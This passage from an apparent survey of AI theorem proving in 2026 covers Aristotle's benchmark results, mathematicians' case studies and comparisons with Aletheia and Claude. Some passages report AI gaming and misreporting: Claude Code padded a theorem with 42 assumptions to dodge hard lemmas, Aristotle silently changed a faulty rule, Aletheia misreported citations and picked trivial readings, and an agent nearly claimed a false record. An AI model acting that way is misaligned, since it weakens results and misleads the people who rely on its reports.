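where θ is the true difference and Cₙ is the interval after n observations. The owner can then stop whenever they like.

Yang's *Formal-AVS* tested seven solvers on 60 Lean theorems about four families of these sequences. Aristotle proved 53 without unapproved axioms. The best general-purpose model limited to one attempt proved 22. None of the single-attempt general-purpose models proved any theorem involving several functions at once, but a version with four rounds of revision proved at least one.

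Aristotle also showed that three of the statements were false, while every other solver had accepted them. Catching such errors is especially useful in this field because a mistaken guarantee could lead someone to end a clinical trial too early.

The test is much weaker as a comparison with general-purpose models. A model with one attempt cannot read Lean's error messages, and four rounds are far fewer than ProofBench's 40 turns. Yang's results show that Aristotle could handle an unfamiliar library well, but not how it would compare with a late-2026 model in a full harness.

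#### The Lean leaderboard

The Lean AI formalization leaderboard collects hard theorems that can be stated mostly with Mathlib's existing definitions. Most already have a published proof on paper. Anyone can propose a problem or submit a solution. In the Lean project's repository for the benchmark, the only criterion is whether comparator accepts the submission, so readability doesn't count.

Aristotle is at an unusual disadvantage here because the organizer used it to prepare many of the problems and usually dropped any that it could solve from a single query. The organizer called this "a testament to the public service that Aristotle provides", and it suggests that in the spring Aristotle was a reasonable way to judge which problems were easy.

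In the Lean rankings of 1 June 2026, ByteDance's Seed Prover led with 45 problems solved. By 23 November, Axiom Math's Axiom Prover led with 264, all submitted between 29 August and 15 October. The set of problems also grew over the year, so the two totals aren't directly comparable.

A team called Humanfia was second with 262. One of its hardest problems was a theorem that John Pardon proved on paper in 2013, which rules out a certain kind of infinite symmetry in three-dimensional spaces. For this problem, Humanfia used three general-purpose models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, with software that repeatedly splits a theorem into smaller ones. The models prove the parts in parallel, and the official checker tests every step. The finished proof filled 5,271 Lean files. The models wrote it, but people built the software, prepared some starting material and chose which existing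 code the models could use.

#### A rival's figures

Logical Intelligence's company post *Aleph Reaches State‑of‑the‑Art Across the Leading Formal Reasoning Benchmarks* (14 May 2026) compares AlephProver with Aristotle on an early version of the Lean leaderboard. AlephProver had solved 31 of 60 problems, Aristotle 27, and Claude Opus 4.7 with human guidance 19. On VeriSoftBench, a set of 100 software verification tasks, the post reports scores of 94% for AlephProver, 69% for Aristotle and 65% for Gemini 3 Pro.

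Logical Intelligence sells a competing product and chose which results to publish, so these figures need independent confirmation. The post also compares AlephProver's 100% on VERINA with Aristotle's 96.8%, which was Harmonic's own figure from the previous December and counted disproofs as solutions. If the May scores on the Lean leaderboard are right, specialized provers still outscored at least one strong general-purpose model that spring. This is consistent with LoCoBench, where Aristotle also beat Opus 4.7.

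### What specialized search still adds

For routine theorems, a specialized prover now adds very little. In one small example, *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (October 2026) tested nine general-purpose models at five levels of effort on ten theorems about the correctness of programs. Anthropic's Fable and Opus models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol proved all ten at every level. Claude Sonnet 5.5, at its lowest effort level, then proved the benchmark's 50 hardest theorems, 48 of them on the first iteration.

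On harder theorems, part of what looks like specialized skill comes from the harness. *h1* (2026) ran the same Claude model in three of them:

| Harness | Problems solved, PutnamBench subset | Problems solved, FATE-X |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 81 | 63 |
| Claude Code with Lean tools and a new prompt | 95 | 73 |
| h1, built for proving | 99 | 83 |

PutnamBench contains problems from a university competition, and FATE-X contains advanced algebra. Plain Claude Code often stopped with a file that the final checker rejected. h1 runs that checker during the session and makes the model continue after a rejection. It also prevents some wasted effort. On one problem, Claude Code with the Lean tools resubmitted an unchanged file 170 times, while h1 revised the file after each of 17 failures and then succeeded.

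A more specialized harness is not always better. *AutoformBench* (2026) compared Claude Code with the benchmark's own standard loop on advanced mathematics. Claude Code completed 20 problems that the standard loop had left unfinished, at a median cost of $56, compared with $120 for the standard loop. In 18 of those cases, both had followed the same mathematical plan and the standard loop had stopped with one or two gaps left, so persistence seems to have mattered more than a better idea. Claude Code also edited more and searched less.

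The strongest evidence for specialization comes from LoCoBench, where Claude Code with Opus 5 solved 41.9% of the problems alone and 79.8% when it could hand the Lean work to AIProver, which has a model trained for that work. But Numina-Lean-Agent, another Lean harness, reached 72.5% with the same Claude model, which suggests that better software accounts for most of the improvement and specialized training for a smaller part.

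Aristotle can play a similar supporting role. *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (2026), a June project, ran it alongside Claude Code and kept whichever proof arrived first. The project used 27 of its 89 submissions to Aristotle, cancelled 17, and discarded the results of 45, mostly because Claude Code had already finished. The 27 successes filled 47 gaps with 1,417 lines of proof. About two-thirds of those lines concerned one family of polynomials, for which Aristotle wrote entire libraries of supporting lemmas.

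Missing background theory was also the obstacle in *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026), a November case study. The researchers wanted to verify that a widely used method for solving large systems of equations converges. Claude stated all 11 lemmas and theorems faithfully and proved 8 of them in three hours. The other three needed facts about Chebyshev polynomials and matrix eigenvalues that Mathlib lacked, and Claude failed again when the researchers asked it to supply them. The researchers then gave Aristotle the whole project and Claude's summary of what was missing, and Aristotle proved the remaining three results in six hours.

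The Hartshorne problem fits the same pattern, since Aristotle had to build a theory of dimension before it could prove the theorem. In each case the missing mathematics was standard and the system had a definite target. The research papers in *LeanMarathon* were less suitable. On Erdős problem 1196, Aristotle ran four times over 24 hours and returned a 24-line file whose only theorem was still a `sorry`. It reported that it needed an inequality equivalent to the fact that

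1 − 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ − 1/4ˢ + …

increases with s. The rival system completed this paper in 3,988 lines and the one on the Erdős–Graham problem in 8,513. The test comes from that system's own developers, but the finished Lean files are stronger evidence than a benchmark score that only a language model has judged.

These cases suggest using Aristotle after a general-purpose model has written the statements and proved what it can. The remaining lemmas are then precisely stated, and Aristotle can draw on the rest of the project. If Aristotle leaves the statements and definitions unchanged, Lean can check its proofs as it does Claude's, so the user loses little more than waiting time if an attempt fails.

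## What mathematicians did with Aristotle in 2026

In 2026, some mathematicians used Aristotle to fill in lemmas for a general-purpose model, and others used it to translate finished arguments into Lean. Some also gave it open problems, and it solved eight from a standard collection in group theory and several in number theory and algebra. Most of the papers on open problems have a Harmonic co-author, and accounts from outside the company are more mixed.

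### Sums with a negative number

The postage stamp problem, which Hans Rohrbach introduced in 1937, is about how far you can count with a few stamp values. Suppose there are three values and every total must use exactly h stamps, with repeats allowed. If the values are 0, 1 and 3 and h = 4, you can make every total from 0 to 10 but not 11. No three non-negative whole numbers do better. In 1955 Alfred Stöhr worked out that the best possible range for each h ends at (h² + 6h + 1)/4, rounded down.

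Melvyn Nathanson, a mathematician at Lehman College in New York, asked what happens if at least one value has to be negative. For h = 2 this makes no difference, because the values −1, 1 and 2 reach Stöhr's limit of 4: 0 = −1 + 1, 1 = −1 + 2, 2 = 1 + 1, 3 = 1 + 2 and 4 = 2 + 2. For h = 3 the same values reach 6, one short of the limit. For h = 4 the best set with a negative value reaches 8 instead of 10.

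*Positivity and Negativity for h-Bases for n* (van Doorn, Monticone and Nathanson, 10 November 2026) studies sets whose sums of h members cover every number from 0 to n. Including a negative number in such a set shortens the range it can cover when h is odd or h = 4, but not for other even h. Wouter van Doorn and Pietro Monticone ran Aristotle, which found the first proofs and checked them in Lean. Nathanson studied those proofs, asked the system about its reasoning through its chat interface, and then wrote new proofs using some of its methods.

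The new proof for h = 2, 6, 10 and so on is short, and an example shows how it works. For h = 6, the values are −2, 2 and 3. Six copies of −2 add up to −12. Replacing a −2 with 2 adds 4 to the total, and replacing it with 3 adds 5. So three replacements can add any whole number from 12 to 15, which gives the totals 0 to 3. Four replacements give 4 to 8, five give 8 to 13, and six give 12 to 18. Together these cover every total from 0 to 18, and 18 is Stöhr's limit for h = 6.

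The three mathematicians report no failed attempts, and they don't say who wrote the Lean statement. The comparison doesn't determine the exact range when h is odd, and they plan a second paper on the exact range for every h. Monticone works at Harmonic, so this was not an independent trial of the product. That doesn't affect the mathematics, because the printed proofs are only a few pages long and any reader can check them.

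### Eight problems from the Kourovka Notebook

Van Doorn, Monticone, Elias Judin and Daniel Morrison had already used Aristotle on a larger set of problems from the Kourovka Notebook, which has collected open problems in group theory since 1965. A group is a collection of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the rotations of a cube, and the result may depend on their order. *On Some Problems from the Kourovka Notebook* (van Doorn, Judin and colleagues, July 2026) gives solutions to eight of the problems, including one from 1969.

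You can multiply n elements of a group in n! different orders, and some of the results may be the same. Problem 18.50 asks whether, for every k from 1 to n!, some group has n different elements that give exactly k different results. S. Kohl first asked this online in 2013, after confirming by computer that the answer is yes for small n.

The answer is yes. Aristotle's construction gives each order its own number, based on which elements come before which. The group contains a special element z that commutes with everything, and the product for order number m is the standard product multiplied by z m times. If multiplying by z four times changes nothing, only the remainder of m after division by 4 matters. For three elements, this gives exactly four results:

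| Order of the elements | 1, 2, 3 | 2, 1, 3 | 1, 3, 2 | 2, 3, 1 | 3, 1, 2 | 3, 2, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number m | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Remainder after division by 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The same method works for any other k.

#### How they got the solutions

The four mathematicians chose the problems. They avoided famous ones and looked for problems close to what Mathlib already covers. They also favoured problems that an explicit example might solve, because they had found Aristotle good at constructing such examples. They report eight solutions but not how many problems they tried, so the success rate is unknown.

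Aristotle wrote the Lean definitions and then the statement of each problem. Most statements were correct and needed little editing. The errors usually came from concepts with several possible definitions, where Aristotle picked the wrong one or mixed them. Some correct statements were awkward to build on. In one, Aristotle spelled out a long formula instead of defining the outer automorphism group, a standard object that Mathlib lacks.

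Aristotle solved some problems soon after that, including 18.50. On others the main difficulty was its "propensity to give up on open problems". The mathematician writing the prompts would then ask for an outline, turn a hard step into a lemma, or restate the problem so that Aristotle no longer recognized it as open. Problem 21.8, for instance, is about permutations of the whole numbers that swap one regularly spaced set with another. Aristotle quickly translated these into permutations of a finite set, which left one hard question about that set. This question looked less like an open problem, and Aristotle more readily tried different strategies on it.

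The tests in *LeanMarathon* include another example of this habit. When Aristotle failed to formalize the paper on Erdős problem 1196, it wrote in its report that the company Math Inc. had already formalized the proof, and cited this as a sign that such work "typically requires a dedicated team effort."

Van Doorn and colleagues say Aristotle found the Kourovka solutions "autonomously", meaning that nobody told it which mathematical steps to take. People still chose the problems, decided which parts to separate out and kept it working.

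#### What the reviewers found

Aristotle wrote a first version of each proof in ordinary language, and the mathematicians rewrote it for human readers. They then sent both versions to the Notebook's editors, who consulted the people who had posed the problems. The editors accepted all eight solutions. They described the first two, which the team submitted in March 2026, as the Notebook's first solutions from an AI system. For one of the others, the proposers replied that a mathematician named Rundström had solved the same problem independently, and the Notebook credits both solutions.

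The review also found two questions that did not match what their authors had meant. Problem 21.147 concerns groups whose elements can be ordered so that adding the same element to both sides of an inequality preserves it. A subgroup, meaning a smaller group inside such a group, is convex if, for some order of this kind, it contains everything that lies between two of its members. The question is whether combining two convex subgroups always gives a convex subgroup.

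Aristotle's first counterexample used pairs of whole numbers. The multiples of (1, 1) and the multiples of (1, −1) each form a convex subgroup. The combined subgroup contains (2, 0), the sum of the two pairs, but not (1, 0), because the coordinates of each of its elements are either both even or both odd. Since (1, 0) lies between (0, 0) and (2, 0) in any suitable order, the combined subgroup is not convex.

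The mathematicians who posed the problem replied that they already knew this example and had meant to ask about groups in which the order of combining elements matters. Aristotle then quickly placed the same example inside a larger group of that kind, and this is the solution in the paper.

Problem 21.149 could not be rescued in this way. The problem was whether certain symmetries of a Dlab group, a special kind of ordered group, can fail to come from the group's own elements. Aristotle proved that they can, and one of the mathematicians who posed it agreed, but he had meant to ask whether they can fail to come from the elements of any larger Dlab group. That question is still open. The Notebook now has the corrected wording, and Aristotle's solution is not among the eight.

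As with Erdős problem 124, Lean could not have detected either mismatch. But these mathematicians asked the proposers before publishing, so their final claims are much more reliable than the first announcement about that problem.

### Other papers that credit Aristotle

Two further papers from Monticone's work at Harmonic report new results. In April, *Global Product Intersection Sets in Semigroups* (2026) settled two problems from a published list about semigroups, which are like groups except that the operation need not be reversible. Asked whether any other problems on the list could be resolved, Aristotle found that two more followed from what it had proved. The original prompt did not define "asymptotically strictly decreasing", and Aristotle used a stronger definition than the list's. The Lean code includes a proof that both definitions give the same answer. Aristotle also drafted the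 paper, which people then rewrote.

*Gaps in Multiplicative Sidon Sets* (May 2026) is about sets of whole numbers in which different pairs always have different products. For example, 2, 3, 4 and 6 can't all belong to such a set, because 2 × 6 = 3 × 4. Aristotle found and verified one theorem about these sets. The human mathematicians then studied a related question more carefully and proved a stronger result. Aristotle formalized that result in Lean, but assumed two published theorems without verifying them.

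Aristotle repaired a faulty proof in *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026). ChatGPT had drafted the proof, which needed a rule that assigned a different pair of objects to each member of a set. ChatGPT's rule sometimes gave two members the same pair. The researchers noticed this only after Aristotle had formalized every result in the paper. They were puzzled that a false argument had passed Lean, so they translated the code back into ordinary language and found that Aristotle had replaced the rule with one that worked. They used the new rule in the published proof.

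Siddhartha Gadgil's case in November 2025 also began with a mistake by ChatGPT, but Aristotle added an assumption to the theorem. The repair to the Erdős paper was more useful because the result still held. In both cases, people learned what had changed only by examining the output after the run.

In some papers, Aristotle only helped with the Lean code. *Mapping Uncharted Symmetries* (2026), a combinatorics paper from May, credits it with closing gaps and translating informal arguments. *Machine-Verifying Toom-Cook Multiplication with Integer Evaluation Points* (2026) verifies a fast method for multiplying large numbers. Researchers wrote the lemma statements, and Aristotle filled in many of the proofs.

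This kind of work depends heavily on how the problems are stated in Lean. *Euclean* (2026) describes a system that translates geometry problems into Lean and reports Aristotle's results on 100 of the translations. Aristotle proved 25 and left 19 unresolved. The other 56 were false or had become trivial in translation. One that it proved concerns a triangle ABC with AB = AC and a point P on BC such that angle BAP is twice angle CAP. If BP = √3 and CP = 1, then AP = √2.

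### The grasshopper problem

The grasshopper problem was the last question at the 2009 International Mathematical Olympiad and the hardest for contestants, who averaged 0.168 points out of 7. A grasshopper starts at 0 and makes n jumps to the right, each of a different whole-number length. There are n − 1 forbidden points, and the final landing point is not one of them. The task is to prove that the grasshopper can always order its jumps so that it never lands on a forbidden point.

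For example, suppose the jumps are 1, 3 and 4, and the forbidden points are 3 and 4. The order 1, 4, 3 is safe because the grasshopper lands on 1, 5 and 8.

Gabriel Lau of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore gave Aristotle this problem in May 2026. Lau wrote the prompt in English and asked for a complete proof that did not rely on the problem being a known result. Aristotle wrote everything in Lean, including the problem statement. Its statement is slightly more general than the original because it allows fewer than n − 1 forbidden points and lets 0 be one of them.

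*Using the Aristotle API for AI-Assisted Theorem Proving in Lean 4* (Lau, 2026) reports a failed attempt in which Aristotle ran for about eight hours and returned four proved lemmas, but the proof of the main theorem was still a single `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.

Aristotle's plan was to score every order by the sum of its permitted landing points and study an order with the highest score. Suppose this order lands on a forbidden point, which adds nothing to the score. Swapping the jump that led there with the next one changes only this landing point. The new point must also be forbidden, because a permitted point would raise the score above the maximum.

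The four lemmas establish this part of the argument, showing, for instance, that the last landing point is the same in every order and that swapping two neighbouring jumps changes only one landing point. According to Aristotle's summary, the remaining step was to count the forbidden points that such swaps reveal and show that there are at least n, which would contradict the assumption. Lau concludes that Aristotle handled the local steps well but not the "global combinatorial bookkeeping".

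The problem was worse than missing bookkeeping, because the plan itself cannot work. The small example already breaks it:

| Order of jumps | Landing points | Forbidden landings | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 4 | 1, 4, 8 | 4 | 9 |
| 1, 4, 3 | 1, 5, 8 | none | 14 |
| 3, 1, 4 | 3, 4, 8 | 3 and 4 | 8 |
| 3, 4, 1 | 3, 7, 8 | 3 | 15 |
| 4, 1, 3 | 4, 5, 8 | 4 | 13 |
| 4, 3, 1 | 4, 7, 8 | 4 | 15 |

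Both highest-scoring orders land on a forbidden point, and the only safe order scores less. This example has two forbidden points and three jumps, so no counting argument can show that a highest-scoring order forces three forbidden points. The four lemmas are true, but a proof of the theorem would need a different score or a different idea.

Aristotle can look for counterexamples, and it should have been able to find one this small. But it never wrote the counting step as a separate lemma, so the file contained no false statement to disprove. This was one run on one problem, so it doesn't establish how often Aristotle follows a hopeless plan. It does suggest caution about counting verified lemmas as progress towards a theorem.

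### Ilin's plasma theorem

Vasily Ilin's project gives a much better idea of Aristotle's success rate on ordinary lemmas. Work on the Lean code ran from 1 to 10 March 2026, ending a week before Aristotle Agent launched. In *Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium*, Ilin (2026) identifies the version only as "Aristotle (March 2026)", presumably the one before the agent.

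Ilin chose the question, which concerns a charged gas in a steady state. The theorem applies to a box whose opposite sides are joined, so a particle that leaves through one side returns through the other. Under certain conditions, the gas must have uniform density and temperature and the standard bell-shaped spread of velocities, the electric field must be zero, and the magnetic field must be constant.

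Google's Gemini DeepThink wrote the informal proof on 28 February, over five rounds of conversation, and Ilin found no mathematical errors in it. Claude Code then wrote the definitions, the theorem statement and most of the Lean. It sent individual lemmas to Aristotle, with these results:

| Result | Submissions | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| Proved | 111 | 9 minutes |
| Disproved | 28 | 29 minutes |
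| Returned with a `sorry` | 66 | 5.6 hours |
| Failed or never started | 15 | not reported |

Aristotle proved or disproved 63% of the 220 submissions. It usually returned these results within half an hour, while its unsuccessful searches often took most of a working day. Ilin therefore recommends breaking proofs into small lemmas and submitting all of them, even those that look hard.

Ilin thinks the disproofs were arguably more valuable than the proofs. Some of the false lemmas lacked an assumption that excludes sets too irregular to have a volume. Others included the claim that certain quantities shrink quickly at high speeds, which is false for the electrical forces in this problem. Claude Code corrected the statements and sent them back to Aristotle, and this cycle became the project's main way of finding errors.

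Claude Code avoided hard lemmas by adding them to the theorem as assumptions. By 4 March the main theorem had 42 assumptions. Lean accepts a theorem like this, but each unnecessary assumption makes it weaker. Ilin repeatedly told Claude to leave a `sorry` instead, and the final version has 12 assumptions.

One mistake remained in the statement after all ten days. When Ilin announced the result, the Mathlib maintainer Sébastien Gouëzel saw that the theorem required some functions to be analytic, meaning that a power series describes them near every point. Ilin had meant to require only that they be differentiable any number of times, which is a weaker condition. Gouëzel had checked a single line and found it "a little bit worrisome that AI can overlook such discrepancies". The corrected theorem requires only two or three derivatives, so it covers more cases than Ilin had intended. At the suggestion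 of Gouëzel and other reviewers, Ilin also added a proof that the 12 assumptions don't contradict one another.

Ilin spent about 50 hours supervising and wrote no code. The project cost $200, the price of a Claude subscription, since Aristotle was free. The same use of Claude would have cost $6,300 at Anthropic's pay-per-use prices.

### Merging Aristotle's code

The published accounts of larger contributions offer little support for Harmonic's claim of "repo-quality" code, because they describe people working by hand before or after Aristotle did its part.

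The most detailed account is *How I use Aristotle* (Monticone, February 2026), which explains how Monticone contributed proofs to a community project to formalize the prime number theorem and related results. The theorem describes how thinly the primes are spread among large numbers. The project used Lean 4.28, but Aristotle still ran 4.24, so Monticone maintained a separate copy of the project for the older version. A script converted each file and marked the finished proofs so that Aristotle would ignore them. Another script sent each remaining gap, marked `sorry` in Lean, as a separate job.

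Monticone then collected the proofs, checked them and put them back into the project by hand. Kim Morrison was surprised that he had not automated this, and Monticone replied that he had "stupidly" been doing it manually and reporting the effort with each contribution. Aristotle was already supplying proofs to a major project before the launch, but with a lot of human help. Some of that help soon became unnecessary because the agent could edit a whole project, and the file for the Erdős paper on distinct multiples already used Lean 4.28 in March.

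In August 2025, Morrison had praised the quality of Harmonic's contributions to Mathlib. But these came from the company's in-house library, and Morrison (2025), in *Harmonic contributions to Mathlib*, thanked Yury Kudryashov in particular for preparing them. Lean users expected less of Aristotle's raw output. In December, Artie Khovanov wrote in Kudryashov's forum thread that Aristotle was not designed to produce readable code, and that "for now proofs must be cleaned up by hand."

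The Kourovka proofs also needed cleaning up, though most date from after the launch. After the editors accepted the solutions, the four mathematicians reorganized the Lean code, improved its documentation and generalized some results so that others could reuse them. They did this partly by hand and partly with Aristotle. In July they were planning to add important definitions and theorems to Mathlib.

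#### Why a finished proof can be hard to reuse

Reviewers may object to code that Lean accepts, as Ilin's next project shows. It began on 27 March, ten days after the launch, and aimed to formalize a theorem of Alexander Grothendieck's that Robin Hartshorne proves in his textbook. Ilin and Brian Nugent wrote the Lean statement by hand, using only Mathlib's definitions, and gave Claude Code the textbook proof to follow. Claude Code wrote most of the 5,000 lines and passed some self-contained lemmas to Aristotle. By 4 April the code contained no `sorry`.

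One of the two, an expert on Mathlib, then spent a week reviewing the code as if it were a contribution to a library. *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part* (Ilin and Nugent, 2026) reports that only one of the 62 new definitions was done properly. One of the others gave a name to the statement that n is less than the dimension of X, which takes a single symbol to write. Lean's automatic tactics depend on how a goal is written, so an unnecessary name can stop them from working. Other definitions covered only the case that this proof needed, so a later user would have to build a general version and connect the two.

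The AI agents, Claude and Codex, spent about two weeks responding to the review. They fixed the confusing file names and made every specific change the reviewer had requested to the theorem statements, but the definitions did not noticeably improve. Claude Code designed the project and is mostly responsible for these problems, and Ilin and Nugent do not assess Aristotle's lemmas separately. But the newer version of Aristotle can also write definitions and organize files, so it is now open to the same kind of criticism.

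Asher and Pellegrino (2026), in *Lean Census*, found similar weaknesses in four large AI-generated libraries, though they did not measure Aristotle on its own. They counted facts proved inside a longer proof, where no other theorem can use them. The AI-generated libraries had 0.81 to 3.22 of these per theorem, compared with 0.21 to 0.64 in Mathlib and two other human-reviewed libraries. The AI systems also marked 14% to 37% of their theorems and definitions as private, which prevents other files from using them, compared with 1% to 4% in the human-reviewed libraries.

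Some of the difference comes from the code's purpose. Mathlib has a separate archive of one-off proofs that people wrote and reviewed, and these contain 0.89 such facts per theorem, about the same as the better AI-generated libraries. A mathematician who only wants to know that a theorem is true has little reason to divide its proof into reusable parts. But only 3.3% of the archive's theorems and definitions are private, so others can still use nearly all of them.

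## Whether Aristotle Agent was the first autonomous mathematician

Aristotle Agent was not the first AI system to answer a research question in mathematics on its own. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), published on 11 February 2026, 34 days before the launch, described Google DeepMind's Aletheia, which had already done so. The 2025 Aristotle system had also solved the easy version of Erdős problem 124 without help. If an autonomous mathematician must also pick worthwhile questions and judge its own results, neither Aletheia nor Aristotle Agent qualified.

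### The parts of a mathematician's work

Someone who produces a new theorem chooses a question, states it precisely, finds a proof, checks it, judges whether the result matters and explains it to others. A system can do some of these steps alone and depend on people for the rest.

The table compares three systems. Aristotle's column relies mainly on its solutions to Kourovka problems in group theory, which are its best-documented research results. It produced most of these solutions after the launch. The last column covers an unreleased version of Claude that wrote a paper about prime numbers in August 2026.

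| Part of the work | Aristotle Agent | Aletheia | Claude, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | No | No | Partly |
| Stating it precisely | Mostly, with some corrections | No | Probably |
| Finding the proof | Yes, sometimes after people restated the problem | Yes, in its best cases | Yes, with a person guiding it |
| Checking the proof | Yes, in Lean | Partly | Partly |
| Judging whether it matters | No | No | No |
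| Explaining it | First draft | First draft | Yes |

Claude's paper began with a request to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how regularly the primes are spread. Anthropic describes the result as an unintended by-product, so nobody had chosen the exact question. The paper names Claude as its author and credits Jarred Sumner with posing the problem and guiding the investigation. Claude offered to write up the findings and recommended that a human number theorist validate them. Two Anthropic mathematicians, Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman, then worked out how the findings related to earlier research. Claude and another employee also produced a Lean version, which passed the comparator tool's check. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* called the result AI's first major advance on the distribution of primes.

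An AI system can easily pick its own questions, but picking good ones is harder. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes an agent instructed to find any open problem whose best known answer a program can check, and to improve on that answer. Its first unattended run, on 26 October, took 1 hour 42 minutes, cost $9.86 and found nothing new. The agent would have claimed a record if an automatic audit hadn't shown that the better answer was already public. *Bolzano* (2026) describes a system that extracts open questions from research papers and works on them without guidance, but people still have to assess its output.

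*Long-Horizon AI Research for Grothendieck Constant* (2026) describes in more detail what goes wrong. A team used AI for a long investigation of the Grothendieck constant, whose exact value is unknown. The system was exceptionally good at technical work but much less reliable at deciding what to do next, which meant weighing how significant a result would be, how much could be learned from a failure and how much work the answer would take to check. When someone told it to reconsider its approach, it often did so well. Aristotle showed a similar weakness on the grasshopper problem, where it stuck to an unworkable plan.

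### Earlier systems

The idea of an automated mathematician dates to 1976, when Douglas Lenat described a program called the Automated Mathematician, or AM. According to *What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026), AM and the later programs Graffiti and HR invented concepts and conjectures and scored them with hand-written measures of interest. AM and Graffiti automated the choice of question, which Aristotle leaves to its users, but they left the proofs to people.

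Aletheia is a much closer rival. It works entirely in ordinary language, using a version of Google's Gemini model in three roles:

1. A generator writes a solution.
2. A verifier looks for errors in it.
3. A reviser corrects the solution and sends it back to the verifier.

The cycle ends when the verifier approves a solution or the system reaches its attempt limit. Feng and colleagues made verification a separate step because they found that the model could detect flaws in a finished answer that it had missed while writing it. They suggest that a long chain of reasoning may make a wrong answer look better supported than it is. The verifier also allows Aletheia to report that it has failed to solve a problem. On a set of PhD-level exercises, it answered fewer than 60% of the questions, but more than 82% of those answers were correct.

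With web search, the model usually cited real papers instead of inventing them, but it sometimes misreported their contents. In one proof it attributed a "classical result" to a 1976 paper that does not contain it.

Aletheia's best result concerns eigenweights, a family of constants in arithmetic geometry. Three mathematicians had calculated some of them but had no general formula. A person asked Aletheia about one type of case and then two others, and it returned a complete solution each time. It used techniques from algebraic combinatorics that the three mathematicians did not know. People wrote the published paper, but all its mathematics came from Aletheia.

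Feng and colleagues grade such results for autonomy and significance. The autonomy grade is H if the core mathematics is human, C if people and AI both contributed something essential, and A if the core mathematics is essentially all from AI. The significance grade runs from 0, for results no harder than a contest problem or student exercise, to 4, for a landmark breakthrough. They rate the eigenweights paper A2, where 2 means publishable in a reputable journal. They rate none of their results 3 or 4, and they warn that level 2 covers nearly everything professional mathematicians publish, from very minor papers to influential ones.

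On this scale, Aristotle's proof for Erdős problem 124 would probably be A0, since it was short enough for a competition. It appeared in late November 2025, just before Aletheia's December run on the Erdős problems. Harmonic could therefore claim an early autonomous result, but it came from the previous version of its product and was at the lowest level of significance. *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) gives the January solution to Erdős problem 728 as an example of more autonomous work, but that solution was a joint effort with GPT-5.2 Pro. The eigenweights paper is stronger evidence of autonomous research than anything Harmonic cited at the launch.

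### Proofs without a referee

Harmonic's strongest argument is that Aristotle was open to the public and returned proofs that no human had to check line by line. Aletheia was not publicly available, and its proofs still needed experts to check them.

Aletheia's own results show how valuable automatic checking could be. In December 2025 Google DeepMind ran it on 700 Erdős problems that Thomas Bloom's website listed as open. Its verifier approved 212 answers, and mathematicians could grade 200 of them as correct or incorrect:

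| Human verdict | Answers | Would a correct Lean check reject it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | Yes |
| Valid, but for an unintended reading of the problem | 50 | No |
| Valid and answered the intended question | 13 | No |

The last column is an inference, since Aletheia doesn't use Lean. But a flawed proof can't pass a sound kernel, so Lean would have rejected more than two-thirds of these answers before they reached the mathematicians.

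The other 63 show the limits of this argument. All of them could in principle pass, yet 50 answered the wrong question, often by making it trivial. Feng and colleagues found that the model tended to interpret ambiguous problems in the easiest way, even when an expert would immediately see that this wasn't the intended meaning. A system that writes its own Lean statements runs the same risk. If a person provides the statements instead, the system is less autonomous.

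A referee also asks whether a result is new, which Lean can't check. Of the 13 answers to the intended question, five were solutions found in the literature, four were rediscoveries of known solutions, and four were new as far as Feng and colleagues could tell. Two of the new answers solved only part of a problem.

Aletheia could also work on more of mathematics because it used ordinary language. Feng and colleagues wrote in February that formal systems could not yet even state the questions of interest on most research frontiers. This limitation also influenced the choice of Kourovka problems for Aristotle. By November the limitation mattered much less to anyone with enough computing power. On 20 November Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean and depends directly only on Mathlib.

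The Lean community's checks on this proof are the best example so far of what people still have to do. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four conditions: the statement is right, the code compiles, the code proves that statement, and the proof is valid. Computers can do nearly all the work for the last three. For the first, specialists had to read Mathlib's definition:

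```
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)
    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1),
    s.re = 1 / 2
```

In words, if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is not a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2. The definition excludes s = 1, where the function has no finite value but Lean must assign one. A reader must also check the library's definition of `riemannZeta`.

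This supports a weaker version of Harmonic's claim. Experts in Lean and number theory had to read a few lines and some definitions instead of 17 million lines, and had done so before the proof existed. But the Riemann hypothesis is famous, so many people had a reason to examine its statement. When Aristotle writes a new lemma for a single user, that user may be the only person who checks its statement.

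Lean bugs are now a weaker objection to Harmonic's argument than they were in the summer. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) describes building a formally verified proof checker in response to the kernel bugs of 2026. The community checked Alpöge's proof with it and with several independent checkers. Breitner had never seen an AI agent try to exploit a kernel bug unless asked to.

### Longer runs and harder problems

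Aristotle Agent's 24 hours of unattended work sounded impressive in March, but much larger efforts soon overtook it.

In June, public AI systems still fell well short of expert mathematicians on First Proof, the most carefully controlled test to date. The test used ten research problems that mathematicians had solved but not published, so no system could have seen the answers. Anyone could enter an earlier trial in February, but nobody could check whether people had helped the AI systems. For the June round, the organizers ran the systems themselves without human help, and 30 mathematicians vetted the answers. Castelvecchi (2026), in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, reports that the best of the four entrants solved six problems. That system, from ETH Zurich, used a panel of three chatbots to check or improve ChatGPT's answers.

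Three of the problems were not solved by any of the four. In some cases they lacked one unexpected idea, and in others they had a sound plan but could not complete the details. Aristotle Agent was not among the entrants, and the rules excluded Aletheia because it wasn't public. The score therefore measures good public systems as of June, not the best private ones.

#### The Navier–Stokes equations

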